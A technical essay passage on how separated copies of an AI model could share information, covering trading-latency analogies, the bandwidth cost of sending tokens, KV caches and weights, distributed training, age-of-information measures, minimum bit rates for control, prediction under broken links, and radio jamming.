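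Wissner-Gross and Freer still prefer a real coordinator, mainly because the exchanges need assurance about the firm's trades. A firm that buys in one market and sells in the other has little overall risk, but neither exchange can confirm in time that the other half of the trade went through, so each may demand a large deposit. A coordinator could send both exchanges a signed certificate. It could also react to events at its own location, whereas a plan that the firm has published in advance to satisfy the exchanges cannot change. Trust among the copies would not solve the deposit problem, because the exchanges would still lack confirmation of the other half of the trade.

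### Local programs and slow corrections

Firms let the program at each exchange trade on its own. According to MacKenzie, its two main sources of information are the local list of buy and sell orders and the feeds from other exchanges. It follows rules set in advance, which usually include keeping its holdings small and ending the day with none. People write and replace these rules far less often than the program trades, much as engineers on Earth send new instructions to a Mars rover far less often than it acts.

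The slow cycle becomes dangerous when a rule is wrong. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. An old trading program that staff had left on one server started up, and the component that should have tracked its orders no longer worked. Staff did not know the program was still there, so they blamed newly installed software and lost time removing it. Fast links could not help while staff misunderstood what one server was running. An owner of AI copies faces the same risk if an update misses one of them, because everyone will still assume it behaves like the rest.

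A former trader told MacKenzie about another firm, where a programmer had swapped a plus for a minus. The program kept doubling its positions, and the programmer took 52 seconds to notice and stop it. The firm lost $3 million, and its manager calculated that another 20 seconds would have bankrupted it. An automatic check would have stopped the program much sooner, but the firm had removed it to save time.

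Current language models are far too slow for these races. News can travel from Aurora to New Jersey and back in the time Google's Neon takes to generate one token. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tested language models in a slower trading simulation built from second-by-second prices. Smaller models answered sooner but often missed complex patterns, and their bad trades cancelled out the benefit of speed. A firm could still have a large model write the rules that its faster programs follow.

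### How far the comparison carries

Microseconds matter in trading because exchanges handle orders one at a time. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders and matching them together in auctions at fixed intervals. If the interval is $\tau$, a lead of $\delta$ is worth only $\delta/\tau$ as much as it is now, so with one auction per second a one-millisecond lead loses 99.9% of its value. Many military and organisational tasks already resemble these auctions. A convoy that learns of a collapsed bridge four milliseconds late loses nothing, because it needs minutes or hours to change its route.

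Trading also requires little coordination between programs. A program in New Jersey needs the price in Aurora, but most of its trades do not depend on what the firm's program there decides. Copies that have to divide up a search area or agree on a landing place need closer coordination, so trading is better evidence about acting on delayed information than about making joint decisions.

Trading shows the effect of delay almost in isolation, because its links are among the best available and nobody is trying to jam them. Rain, fog and gales interrupt some of them, but MacKenzie's sources said that a good microwave link works well over 99% of the time. McKay Brothers' *Metro Wireless Networks* calls interference from other users a considerable risk on crowded routes, which the company dealt with by buying exclusive rights to a frequency band. In a war, an enemy would ignore those rights and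 transmit on the band.

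## What it costs to send text, internal state or weights

Trading firms can send market data over a low-capacity microwave link because a price change takes very few bits. Copies of an AI model may exchange much more data. One copy can send another the text in its context, the internal state it has computed from that text, or changes to its weights. Internal state takes tens of thousands of times as many bits as the text behind it, so a link that carries text easily may be too slow to be useful for sending internal state or weight changes.

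### The size of one context

A copy of Qwen 3 8B, an open language model with about 8 billion weights, might have 40,000 tokens in its context, or roughly a hundred pages. A computer stores each token as an ID, the number of its entry in the model's vocabulary. At four bytes per ID, the context takes up 160 kilobytes, about the same as the plain text would.

The KV cache for the same context is far larger. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, gives the model's dimensions. It has 36 layers, and for every token each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, each a list of 128 numbers. With two bytes per number, one token takes

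$$36 \times (8 + 8) \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes},$$

or 144 KiB, and 40,000 tokens take 5.9 gigabytes. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, use a Wi-Fi link of 300 megabits per second as an example of a link outside a data centre. At that rate the cache would take 157 seconds and the token IDs 4 milliseconds.

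The model's weights, at two bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes, less than three times the size of the cache. Once the context passes about 110,000 tokens, the cache is larger than the weights.

The table adds two slower rates to illustrate a working radio link and one that distance or jamming has cut to a hundredth of its speed. It leaves out latency and the extra bits for error correction.

| What the copy sends | Size | 300 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 10 kbit/s |
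|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written report of 500 tokens | 2 kB | 0.05 ms | 16 ms | 1.6 s |
| The 40,000 tokens as IDs | 160 kB | 4 ms | 1.3 s | 2 min |
| A change to every weight, 4 bits each | 4 GB | 107 s | 9 hours | 37 days |
| The KV cache of the 40,000 tokens | 5.9 GB | 157 s | 13 hours | 55 days |
| All the weights | 16 GB | 7 min | 36 hours | 148 days |

### Rebuilding the state from the tokens

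Copies with the same weights rarely need to send the cache. If the receiver runs the same tokens through the same weights, it gets the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. The sender transmits 160 kilobytes of tokens instead of a 5.9-gigabyte cache, but the receiver has to compute the cache itself.

*When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) gives a simple rule for choosing between the two. Let $s$ be the size of the cache per token, $R$ the number of tokens per second that the receiver can read, and $B$ the data rate of the link. For $n$ tokens, recomputing takes $n/R$ and sending takes $ns/B$, so sending is faster only if

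$$B > sR.$$

Sending a cache is faster than recomputing it only above a threshold data rate, which does not depend on the length of the context. For the model GLM-5.3 on a current server, which reads 52,200 tokens per second, the threshold is about 20 gigabits per second. One cache store in the tests reached only 14 gigabits per second, and fetching a cache from it was always slower than recomputing it. *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports a threshold in a similar range for two other models. Recomputing could be the better choice in five of eight cases over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but sending was always better at 25 and above.

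By this rule, sending the cache for Qwen 3 8B at 300 megabits per second is faster than recomputing it only if the receiver processes fewer than 254 tokens per second. A small computer on a drone might be that slow. At one megabit per second, the threshold falls below one token per second, so almost any machine that can run the model will recompute the cache faster than it could receive it.

Compression does little to change this. Kriuk and Ng (2025), in *Q-KVComm*, shrank the caches of two small models by a factor of five to seven. At best, that would cut the 157 seconds to 23 and leave the cache more than 5,000 times as large as the token IDs. Their quality scores measure how relevant and well formed an answer is, not whether it is correct. *Efficient KV Cache Migration for Geo-Distributed LLM Inference in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026) halves the traffic by sending intermediate results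 from which the receiver can compute the keys and values.

A cache, unlike text, is also tied to the weights that produced it. Khare tested pairs of Qwen models whose caches have the same shape but whose weights differ. When the 4-billion-weight model answered school science questions from the 8-billion model's cache, it got 83% right, compared with 87% from its own. When the 8-billion model used the 4-billion model's cache, its score fell from 91% to 39%, and in two pairs of smaller models the score fell to the level of guessing. These models differ much more than two versions of one model would, but an owner whose update has missed some copies could not rely on the old and new versions using each other's caches, although they could still exchange text.

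Camera and sensor data cannot be reduced to token IDs as text can. An image enters the model as lists of continuous numbers, which the receiver cannot look up in a vocabulary. In Qwen 3 8B, each list takes 8 KiB, while a token ID takes four bytes. The receiver therefore needs the image itself. An uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is 6.2 megabytes, nearly 40 times the size of the hundred pages of text, and takes 50 seconds to send at one megabit per second. Ordinary image compression can reduce that tenfold or more, with some loss of detail. The sender could also describe the scene in a sentence, but the receiver could not then check the image for details the sender left out.

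### Internal state in place of a written report

Although tokens are compact, researchers want copies to exchange internal state, mainly because models read quickly but write slowly. Rossi and colleagues found that three copies of Qwen 3 8B took a median of 73 seconds to read their material and write reports on it. A copy that sends its internal state can skip the writing, and it does not have to leave out details that the receiver might need.

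*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the most direct approach, a system called LatentMAS. Each copy reasons without words by feeding its internal output back in as the next input, then passes its entire cache to the next copy. Rossi and colleagues report that this raised average accuracy by 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points compared with sending text and made the work about four times as fast. The LatentMAS researchers also prove that a copy that receives the cache gives the same outputs as one that takes in the sender's outputs directly. Sending the cache saves work, but the receiver could compute everything in it from the same inputs.

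Rossi and colleagues looked for a way to avoid sending the whole cache. In their main experiment, three copies of a model each read at least 40,000 tokens of different Wikipedia articles. A fourth copy, which had seen none of the articles, then answered questions that depended on all of them, such as what the highest elevation is in each of the five largest American states.

Their method, CacheBack, works as follows:

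1. Each sender reads its articles and takes 40 steps of wordless reasoning.
2. The receiver sends its question, and the sender runs the question through the cache it already has.
3. The sender scores every position in its context by how much attention the words of the question pay to it, with extra credit for positions that matter strongly to just one part of the question.
4. It sends the best-scoring stretches up to a fixed budget, together with the results of the 40 reasoning steps.
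5. The receiver reads these and answers.

In the comparison, the senders wrote text reports in reply to the same question. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every part of the reference answer.

| Model | Positions left out | Correct, text | Correct, CacheBack | Median time, text | Median time, CacheBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75% | 40.7% | 55.3% | 612 s | 192 s |
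| Ministral 3 14B | 97% | 38.7% | 59.3% | 1,537 s | 193 s |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75% | 52.0% | 59.3% | 603 s | 201 s |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 87.5% | 38.7% | 50.0% | 131 s | 102 s |

The researchers chose these settings from several per model, which could make the method look better than it is. But when the senders left out 94% of positions for every model, CacheBack still beat text on both accuracy and time with all four. With only 50 questions, the gains for Gemma and Nemotron could be due to chance. The average gain over the four models, 13.5 points, is less likely to be, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 20.3.

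The times depend heavily on the set-up. All 50 questions arrived at once on a single machine with eight processors, so slow writing by one copy also delayed others in the queue. The links inside that machine carry 450 gigabytes per second, so sending took almost no time. Two copies on a lightly loaded machine would gain less. Rossi and colleagues note that the advantage also shrinks when sending takes longer than the writing it replaces.

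Much of the accuracy came from using the receiver's question to choose what to send. With 94% of positions left out, Qwen's accuracy fell from 46% to 23% when the senders selected by an unrelated question instead. In a second experiment, four copies read successive parts of a long document, each passing a selection to the next. Qwen answered 54% of questions correctly with CacheBack and 39% with text, even though information from the first part had to pass through several rounds of selection.

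With CacheBack, the receiver can rebuild the selected state by reading the selected words, so the sender can transmit those words as token IDs instead of sending the state itself. Over the 300-megabit link, this cut the time per message from 664 milliseconds to 9. Nearly all of the remaining time is spent sending the 40 reasoning steps, which have no token IDs and take up 8 KiB each. On a poor link, a copy could keep most of the method's advantage by sending well-chosen excerpts as ordinary text.

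A receiver needs less of the sender's state if it has already seen the problem. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen 3 4B pass its cache to another with parts blanked out. They divided the cache into 288 groups. When the receiver could also see the problem, 10 groups were enough for 88% accuracy on school mathematics, against 92% with all 288. When it could not see the problem, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. Separated copies usually face this second case, since they communicate mainly to report what the others have not seen. CacheBack worked with much less of the cache because it dropped irrelevant words and kept the full state for the rest, whereas Chen and colleagues removed part of the state for every word.

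Another option is to send a fixed-size summary. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) gave each of two copies of a very small Qwen model half the paragraphs and trained an add-on that condenses the sender's cache to the size of a single token's. The receiver gave exactly the right answer 25% of the time and finished in 94 milliseconds, compared with 21% and 502 milliseconds for text messages of up to 200 tokens. However, the summary is about 140 times as large as the text it replaced, and the researchers had trained the add-on on questions of the same kind, which gave it an advantage over the text messages.

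A receiver's score can improve even if it doesn't use the content of what it was sent. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tests whether the content matters by replacing the sender's cache with one from a different example. The content clearly mattered when the sender knew something that the receiver needed, but elsewhere the effect was limited or undetectable. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adds a second control, in which the receiver writes itself a message of the same kind with the same amount of computation. This distinguishes the other copy's help from the benefit of thinking for longer. When copies have seen the same things, much of the apparent benefit of communication may come from the extra thinking.

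### What the receiver has room for

Every model has a context limit, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. If the limit is $L_R$, the receiver's own instructions take up $H_R$ positions, its answer needs $O_R$, and each of $M$ senders contributes $B_i$, then

$$H_R + (B_1 + B_2 + \dots + B_M) + O_R \le L_R.$$

This limit applies even if sending takes no time or bandwidth. In the Wikipedia experiment, three full caches of 40,000 tokens or more left Qwen no room to answer any question, and Nemotron also ran out of room. Compressing each entry does not help, since the receiver still has to hold the same number of positions. The senders had divided up the reading because it was too much for one copy, and sending the full caches gave the receiver all of it.

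Ministral and Gemma did have room for all the positions, but both ran faster with a selection. Ministral's median time fell from 1,041 seconds with all positions to 193 seconds with one in 32, and its accuracy rose from 44% to 59%. Gemma was slightly more accurate with all positions, at 62% against 59% with a quarter of them, but took nearly twice as long.

The problem grows with the number of copies. In the imagined Google with an AI chief executive and 30,000 AI middle managers, contexts of 40,000 tokens each would add up to 1.2 billion tokens. A server that reads as fast as the one running GLM-5.3 would need more than six hours to read them all once, and by then many of the contexts would be out of date. The firm could divide the reading among many servers, but then no single copy would have read everything. Even with faster links, it would need some copies to summarise for others. These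 would form layers of management, though fewer than a human firm has.

### Sharing what copies have learned

Hinton argues that copies can pool their learning by sharing weight changes. In the usual form of training across many machines, each copy computes a change at every step, then waits for the average of all the changes before continuing. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives link speeds of 64 and 900 gigabytes per second inside a data centre. At the higher speed, sending all 16 gigabytes of Qwen's weights would take about a fiftieth of a second.

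DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each copy trains alone for $H$ steps on its own data. The copies then average their total weight changes and apply the result with momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging. Exchanging once every $H$ steps divides the total traffic by $H$, but the traffic for each exchange comes in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments and sends them in turn while training continues.

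Both versions still make every copy wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes this wait. A central program collects fragments from whichever copies are ready, allows a short grace period for late ones, and sends back the merged result. It can proceed with only one copy and leaves missing copies out of the average. The copies' weights are therefore no longer always the same, a loss of consistency that the team accepts so that training can continue through failures and broken links.

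Decoupled DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth than ordinary training. In a simulation of eight data centres training a model with 5 billion weights at one second per step, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the processors busy 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 if the copies rounded each number in their weight changes to four bits. With two sites, five seconds per step and processors busy only half the time, 30 megabits per second was enough.

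*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a real run, which trained a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the conventional method had no extra link capacity, which a planned project would have arranged.

To test resilience, the team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight separate groups, 88% of the computing time went into useful training. The share was 58% for a conventional system that could shrink and regrow around failures, and 27% for one that could not. The finished models scored about the same on tests of language and vision.

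These figures do not carry over directly to copies in the field. In these runs, each fragment was exchanged at least once every 24 steps or so, which is two minutes at five seconds per step. At one megabit per second, sending a change to all of Qwen's weights at four bits per number takes nine hours in each direction, and the runs don't show whether averaging still works well after copies have been apart that long. Coarser rounding would shorten the transfer, but it raised the model's prediction error by 32% at two bits per number and by 83% at one bit.

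A copy that has been out of contact too long must also fetch the current weights and the training program's running averages from another copy before it can resume. Together these are three times the size of the weights alone. For Qwen they come to about 48 gigabytes, which takes more than four days to send at one megabit per second.

The central program is another weak point, since copies that cannot reach it cannot share anything. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tested a method that can work without one. In each round, the copies form random pairs, and each pair averages its weights. One round roughly halves the squared differences between the copies. A failed link only leaves the weights slightly less alike, whereas in standard DiLoCo it can abort the whole exchange. Pairwise averaging would suit ships or aircraft that occasionally come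 within range of each other, although each meeting still requires sending data for billions of weights.

Copies that learn separately in the field no longer have identical weights until they next synchronise fully, a side effect that Hinton's argument leaves out. Small differences may do little harm, but the longer the copies learn alone, the less they can rely on reading each other's caches or predicting each other's decisions. An owner might prefer to freeze the weights during a mission and wait until afterwards to merge what the copies have learned.

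Sending Hinton's trillion bits is realistic inside a data centre, where it would take about 0.3 seconds over the links in the CacheBack experiment. It would take three to eight minutes between the American regions in Google's run, eleven days over a one-megabit-per-second radio link, and more than three years over a link of ten kilobits per second. The real traffic would probably be greater, because a trillion bits allows only one bit for each of a trillion connections, and one bit was too coarse in Google's tests. Using four bits per connection would make all of these times four times as long.

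A copy at the front that discovers something urgent should therefore usually send it as text. A 500-token report takes under two seconds to send even at ten kilobits per second, and the other copies can act on it as soon as they read it, without new weights. Some skills are hard to put into words, such as telling a new kind of decoy from a real vehicle by faint differences in a radar image. The other copies would need example images or new weights to learn that, and they may have to wait for a better link to receive either.

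## How stale information is measured and when it still serves

A copy that is waiting for a better link has to work from the last news it received. Engineers measure how old that news is by its age of information, the time since the newest update a receiver holds was generated. If that update carries the timestamp $u(t)$, the age at time $t$ is

$$A(t) = t - u(t).$$

Plotted against time, the age forms a sawtooth. It rises by one second every second, and when a fresher update arrives, it drops to the time that update took to arrive.

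Latency determines only how far the age drops when an update arrives. Suppose a ship reports its position once an hour over a link with a latency of one second. Each report is a second old when it arrives, but the receiver's information is an hour old just before the next one, and half an hour old on average. Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides (2015), in *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management*, named the age just before each drop the peak age. Peak age matters most when a task fails as soon as information passes a certain age.

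### How sending more can make the news older

Sending updates more often lowers the age until they start to queue. In the simplest model, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, updates arise at random moments, $\lambda$ per second on average. The link delivers them in order and takes a random time over each, so that it could deliver $\mu$ per second if it never stood idle. The load is $\rho = \lambda/\mu$. The survey by Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), *Age of Information*, gives the average age as

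$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho}\right).$$

The term $1/\rho$ is large when updates are rare, and the last term is large when they queue. The table shows the result for a link that can deliver one update per second. The last column is for a sender that keeps only one update waiting and replaces it with any newer one.

| Updates sent per second | Average latency, in order | Average age, in order | Average age, newest replaces waiting |
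|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 s | 11 s | 11 s |
| 0.53 | 2.1 s | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| 0.9 | 10 s | 10 s | 2.5 s |
| 0.99 | 100 s | 100 s | 2.4 s |

When updates are sent in order, the age of the receiver's information is lowest at a load of about 0.53, which leaves the link idle 47% of the time. An operator who wanted to deliver as much data as possible would run the link almost continuously, but the receiver's record, though complete, would be a minute or two out of date.

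Replacing old updates solves this because a vehicle's current position usually makes its earlier ones unnecessary. Costa and colleagues point out that some receivers need the earlier positions, for example to estimate a trend. Replacement can also raise the average age of the information if the sender abandons an update during transmission whenever a newer one appears. If every transmission takes exactly one second and five new updates arise per second, fewer than 1% are completed and the average age rises to about 30 seconds.

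The effect also appears on real aircraft. Tripathi, Kadota and colleagues (2022), in *WiSwarm*, flew small drones that filmed moving cars and sent the pictures over WiFi to a computer, which told each drone where to fly. With ordinary WiFi, they had to cut the rate to five pictures per second before even two drones could follow their cars. Their own software kept only the newest picture on each drone and sent it when the computer asked. The computer always asked the drone with the largest value of

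$$w \, p \, A^2,$$

where $w$ is the importance of its information (here, how fast its car was moving relative to the drone), $p$ the chance that a transmission succeeds and $A$ the current age.

With two drones, this cut the average age from 0.19 to 0.09 seconds and the tracking error from 1.85 to 0.30 metres. Five drones had an average age of 0.16 seconds, not much better than the two on ordinary WiFi, but their error was only 0.36 metres, so average age does not explain the whole improvement. Occasional long gaps probably matter more, since a car can leave the camera's view during one. In a ground test with 14 senders, ordinary WiFi at 50 pictures per second delivered more data than the new software, but the data were almost 50 times as old on average.

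Copies that share a link also compete for it. If ten copies share the one-update-per-second link equally and the link sends updates in order, each copy's news is at least about 17 seconds old on average, according to the formulas in *The Age of Information* (Yates and Kaul, 2016). If the copies pass news along a chain instead, each relay makes it older. Yates (2018) proved in *The Age of Information in Networks* that, for a broad class of such chains, the age at the end is the sum of independent contributions from each step.

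Where no radio link connects the groups, a drone can carry updates between them. *Age of Gossip With Cellular Drone Mobility* (Srivastava and Ulukus, 2026) analyses a drone that moves at random among disconnected groups and transmits to whichever it is visiting. The paper measures age as the number of updates a receiver is behind the source. This age grows in proportion to the number of groups and depends on whichever is slower, travel or transmission. Suppose there are ten groups, and the drone transmits once a minute and moves on once an hour on average. Each group then receives an update every ten minutes on average, but the updates come in bursts of about 60, separated by about nine hours of silence that a faster radio would not shorten.

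Too many messages can also overload the receiver. Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms*, simulated ten drones, each running its own copy of the language model Gemma 4 26B, that had to count moving survivors after a disaster. When every drone passed on every event, the drones exchanged 6 to 7 megabytes and completed only 70 to 85% of missions. Typically, one or more drones failed to land or shut down properly at the end. When a simple program compared each message with recent ones from the same neighbour and forwarded only what seemed new, the drones completed every mission and exchanged less than half a megabyte.

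The comparison does not isolate the effect of sending less, because the second version also kept each copy's context better organized. Results were worst when the models decided what to forward. They made more than 1,000 such decisions per run and never completed a mission, because most of the drones did not get ready to start.

### When old news does harm

The age of information rises even when nothing has changed. Suppose one of the supply boats received a report at noon that the north harbour was clear. At three o'clock the report is three hours old, but it does no harm if the harbour is still clear. If someone laid mines at half past two, the report has been wrong for half an hour.

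Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, proposed a measure that counts only that half hour. The basic measure is zero while the receiver's estimate is right, and otherwise equals the time since the estimate was last right. Counting errors would miss how long each one lasts. In their example, a machine overheats while its monitor shows a normal temperature, and the damage grows the longer the error continues.

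The boat cannot calculate this measure itself because it would need to know about the mines. A sender that sees the harbour can calculate it if it also knows what the boat believes. In the model of Maatouk and colleagues, the sender learns this from the receiver's acknowledgements. If the sender and the boat are copies of one AI, the sender could also, in principle, run the boat's last known context through the same weights to work out what the boat now assumes. It could then transmit only when that assumption is wrong. The boat would take silence to mean that nothing had changed, which is safe only if it can tell deliberate silence from a broken or jammed link.

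Small errors may not matter either. In *A Novel Indicator for Quantifying and Minimizing Information Utility Loss*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025) multiply a penalty for delay by a penalty for error, and set both according to what each robot's task can tolerate. In their simulations, robot teams that used this measure to decide which messages to send were about 33% more reliable at their tasks than teams that used plain age, and 44% more reliable than teams that used the age of incorrect information.

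How fast errors grow as a report ages depends on what is being reported. Suppose a boat drifts at random and is typically 10 metres from its last reported position after one second. Yates and Kaul note that the average squared error of such a random walk grows in proportion to age, so the typical error at an age of $A$ seconds is $10\sqrt{A}$ metres. Tripling the age therefore multiplies the error by only about 1.7. The typical error is 19 metres at an average age of 3.5 seconds, 33 metres at 11 seconds, and 600 metres an hour after a report.

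Other systems behave very differently. Let $g$ be the factor by which an existing deviation grows on its own in each time step, and let $\sigma$ be the typical size of a new random disturbance. After $A$ steps without an update, the average squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{2(A-1)}\right),$$

which is the one-variable case of a formula that Yates and colleagues give. If $\sigma$ is one metre and each deviation halves by itself, as it might for a ship on a mooring, the typical error levels off at 1.15 metres however old the news is. If deviations persist ($g = 1$), as for the drifting boat, the error is 3.2 metres after ten steps. If they double at each step, it is 591 metres after ten steps and about 600 kilometres after twenty.

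Old information remains useful for things that stay put or return to a known state. A copy can work from a month-old map of the coastline and, for many purposes, an hour-old report of a slow convoy. It cannot balance an unstable machine from old readings, because the errors grow exponentially.

### The fewest bits that can keep a system stable

Control theorists have worked out how much information it takes to control a machine from a distance when its errors grow over time. Suppose a controller knows only that an error lies within a certain range. One step later, the range is $g$ times as wide. A message that can take $M$ values can tell the controller which of $M$ parts of the range contains the error. The uncertainty shrinks only if $M$ is larger than $g$.

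Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the smallest sufficient number, for a system with one variable and random disturbances, is

$$M = \lfloor g \rfloor + 1,$$

where $\lfloor g \rfloor$ is $g$ rounded down. If message lengths may vary, the minimum is $\log_2 g$ bits per step on average. This is the data-rate theorem of networked control, and it amounts to one bit for each time the error would double. If a drone's tilt would double ten times a second without correction, a remote controller needs at least ten bits per second to keep it upright. Neither a better algorithm nor a more intelligent model could manage with fewer, because it could not find out which correction to make.

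If $g$ is below two, a single bit per step is enough. Most of the time the bit indicates only whether the error is positive or negative, and the controller pushes the other way. Every few steps, the bit instead indicates whether the error is still within the expected range. If it is not, the controller widens the range until the range contains the error again.

This keeps the error finite but not necessarily small. If no disturbance exceeds $B$, the best guarantee with one bit per step is an error of at most $B/(1 - g/2)$. That limit is $4B$ for $g = 1.5$ and $20B$ for $g = 1.9$.

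For systems with several unstable motions, the minimum data rate depends only on the product of the motions' growth factors. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) builds on this result. The bits needed for each unstable motion therefore add up, while motions that die down by themselves need none. Disturbances and delays cannot lower the requirement, as *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes. The result of Kostina and colleagues still holds if messages arrive with a constant delay or a small share of them is lost.

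Ten bits per second is a thousandth of what even the ten-kilobit link of the earlier examples can carry. In practice, gaps in the link are more dangerous than a low data rate, because the controller receives nothing during a gap. Congestion and interference on a shared channel add to the gaps, so *Information Age-Controllability Trade-offs in Communication-Constrained Networks* (2026) recommends planning the transmissions together with the control task. It is safer to put the controller on the drone, where it gets its data from the drone's own sensors without a link. The copies then need the link only for slower decisions, such as who searches where.

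### What prediction can replace

Suppose a truck was driving at 20 metres per second when it last reported, 30 seconds ago. If it has roughly kept its speed and direction, a copy that assumes so will locate it almost exactly, while a copy that assumes it is still at the reported position will be wrong by about 600 metres. If the truck stopped just after the report, the reverse is true.

*Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) tested a more general form of prediction with three simulated drones that shared one policy and explored an unknown area together. Whenever a drone lost contact with both others, a small neural network used what the drone had seen and heard so far to predict the combined message it should have received. The drone used the prediction to decide where to fly but never entered it in its map,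 so that predictions could not be mistaken for observations.

| Condition | Area covered | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| All links working | 92.4% | 10.3 |
| Links failing 30% of the time, with prediction | 91.0% | 8.7 |
| No links at all | 83.4% | 31.9 |
| Links failing 30% of the time, missing messages left blank | 70.3% | 54.9 |

With prediction, the drones did about as well as with perfect links. Replacing missing messages with zeros was worse than having no links at all, because the drones treated the zeros as a real message. A receiver evidently needs a way to distinguish a missing message from a real one.

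However, this was a fairly mild test. The simulation drew new random link failures at each step, so a 30% failure rate would cut a drone off from both partners only about 9% of the time, and rarely for long. Distance also broke some links, though. When the links were permanently off, coverage fell by nine points and collisions tripled, apparently even though the predictor was still running.

Lai and Tsai (2026), in *Predictive Lightweight MARL for Resilient Coverage in Sparse-Signaling Aerial Networks*, tested longer gaps between updates. Their four simulated drones provided radio coverage for 240 people on the ground and exchanged positions as rarely as every 50 seconds. Each drone estimated the others' movements in between, and coverage stayed above 80%. When one drone failed, coverage dipped to about 81%, compared with about 65% for drones that relied on the last reported positions. Prediction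 worked over such long gaps partly because the people moved at no more than half a metre per second, or 25 metres in 50 seconds, and the drones adjusted their own movements to match.

A predictor can use only the information that an old report still carries about the present. According to Yates and colleagues, that information can only shrink with age if what happens next depends only on the present state and the timing of reports does not depend on that state.

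Suppose a harbour is equally likely to be open or closed in the long run, and has a 5% chance of switching each hour. An hour after a report, there is a 95% chance that the report is still right. After ten hours this falls to 67%, and after a day to 54%, hardly better than tossing a coin. A more capable model might estimate the 5% more accurately or know about a planned closure, but it could not tell from the old report whether the harbour had switched.

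Because copies share a policy, they may need fewer messages about each other's intentions and movements than people do. But if a boat sinks on its way to the harbour, a copy will keep predicting that the boat is on course until a report gets through.

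## How jamming weakens a radio link and what anti-jam methods recover

An enemy can stop a report from getting through by jamming the link, which means transmitting interference that reaches the receiver, on the frequencies it is tuned to, with enough power to drown out the sender. Encryption does not prevent this because, as USAFA ECE's *Reading — EP for Communications*, a lesson from the US Air Force Academy, points out, it hides the content of a message but does not protect the signal that carries it.

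Because jamming acts on receivers, it can block one direction of a link and leave the other open. The textbook *EW 102* gives the example of a drone that sends data to the ground. A jammer has to reach the ground station's receiver to block the data, but it would have to reach the drone to block the operator's commands. A copy close to a jammer may therefore receive nothing from the others while its own reports still reach them. It could not confirm that the reports had arrived, because it could not receive the acknowledgements.

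### Power at the receiver

The jamming-to-signal ratio is the jammer's power divided by the power of the wanted signal, both measured at the receiver. In free space, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J G_J}{P_T G_T}\left(\frac{d_T}{d_J}\right)^2,$$

where $P_T$ and $P_J$ are the powers of the sender and the jammer, and $d_T$ and $d_J$ are their distances from the receiver. The antenna gains $G_T$ and $G_J$ express how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver.

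Suppose a copy transmits with 1 watt to a receiver 10 kilometres away, a 10-watt jammer is 1 kilometre from that receiver, and all the antennas are equal. The jammer's signal arrives 1,000 times as strong as the copy's, with a factor of 10 from its greater power and a factor of 100 from being ten times closer. That ratio is 30 decibels (dB), because every 10 dB stands for a factor of ten.

Distance matters more than power in this example. Pirayesh and Zeng note in *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) that a $10 USB device can serve as a 0.1-watt jammer. From 100 metres away, it would do as much harm as the 10-watt jammer at 1 kilometre.

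The formula also gives the range within which the link overcomes the jammer, or "burns through". If the receiver can tolerate a jamming-to-signal ratio of up to $M$, the sender must be within

$$d_T \le d_J \sqrt{M \, \frac{P_T G_T}{P_J G_J}}.$$

A radio that needs a signal ten times as strong as the jamming has $M = 0.1$ and would work only within 100 metres of the sender. To work at 10 kilometres, it would have to tolerate jamming 1,000 times as strong as the signal, or $M = 1{,}000$.

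A jammer's distance from the receiver can decide whether a link works. In a problem from *Objective 3.10*, another Air Force Academy lesson, a missile site receives aircraft positions by radio from 80 kilometres away. The site's receiver works as long as the signal reaching it has at least 6% of the jammer's power. The signal has 6.6% when the jamming aircraft is 75 kilometres from the site, so the link works, but at 50 kilometres it has 2.9% and the link fails.

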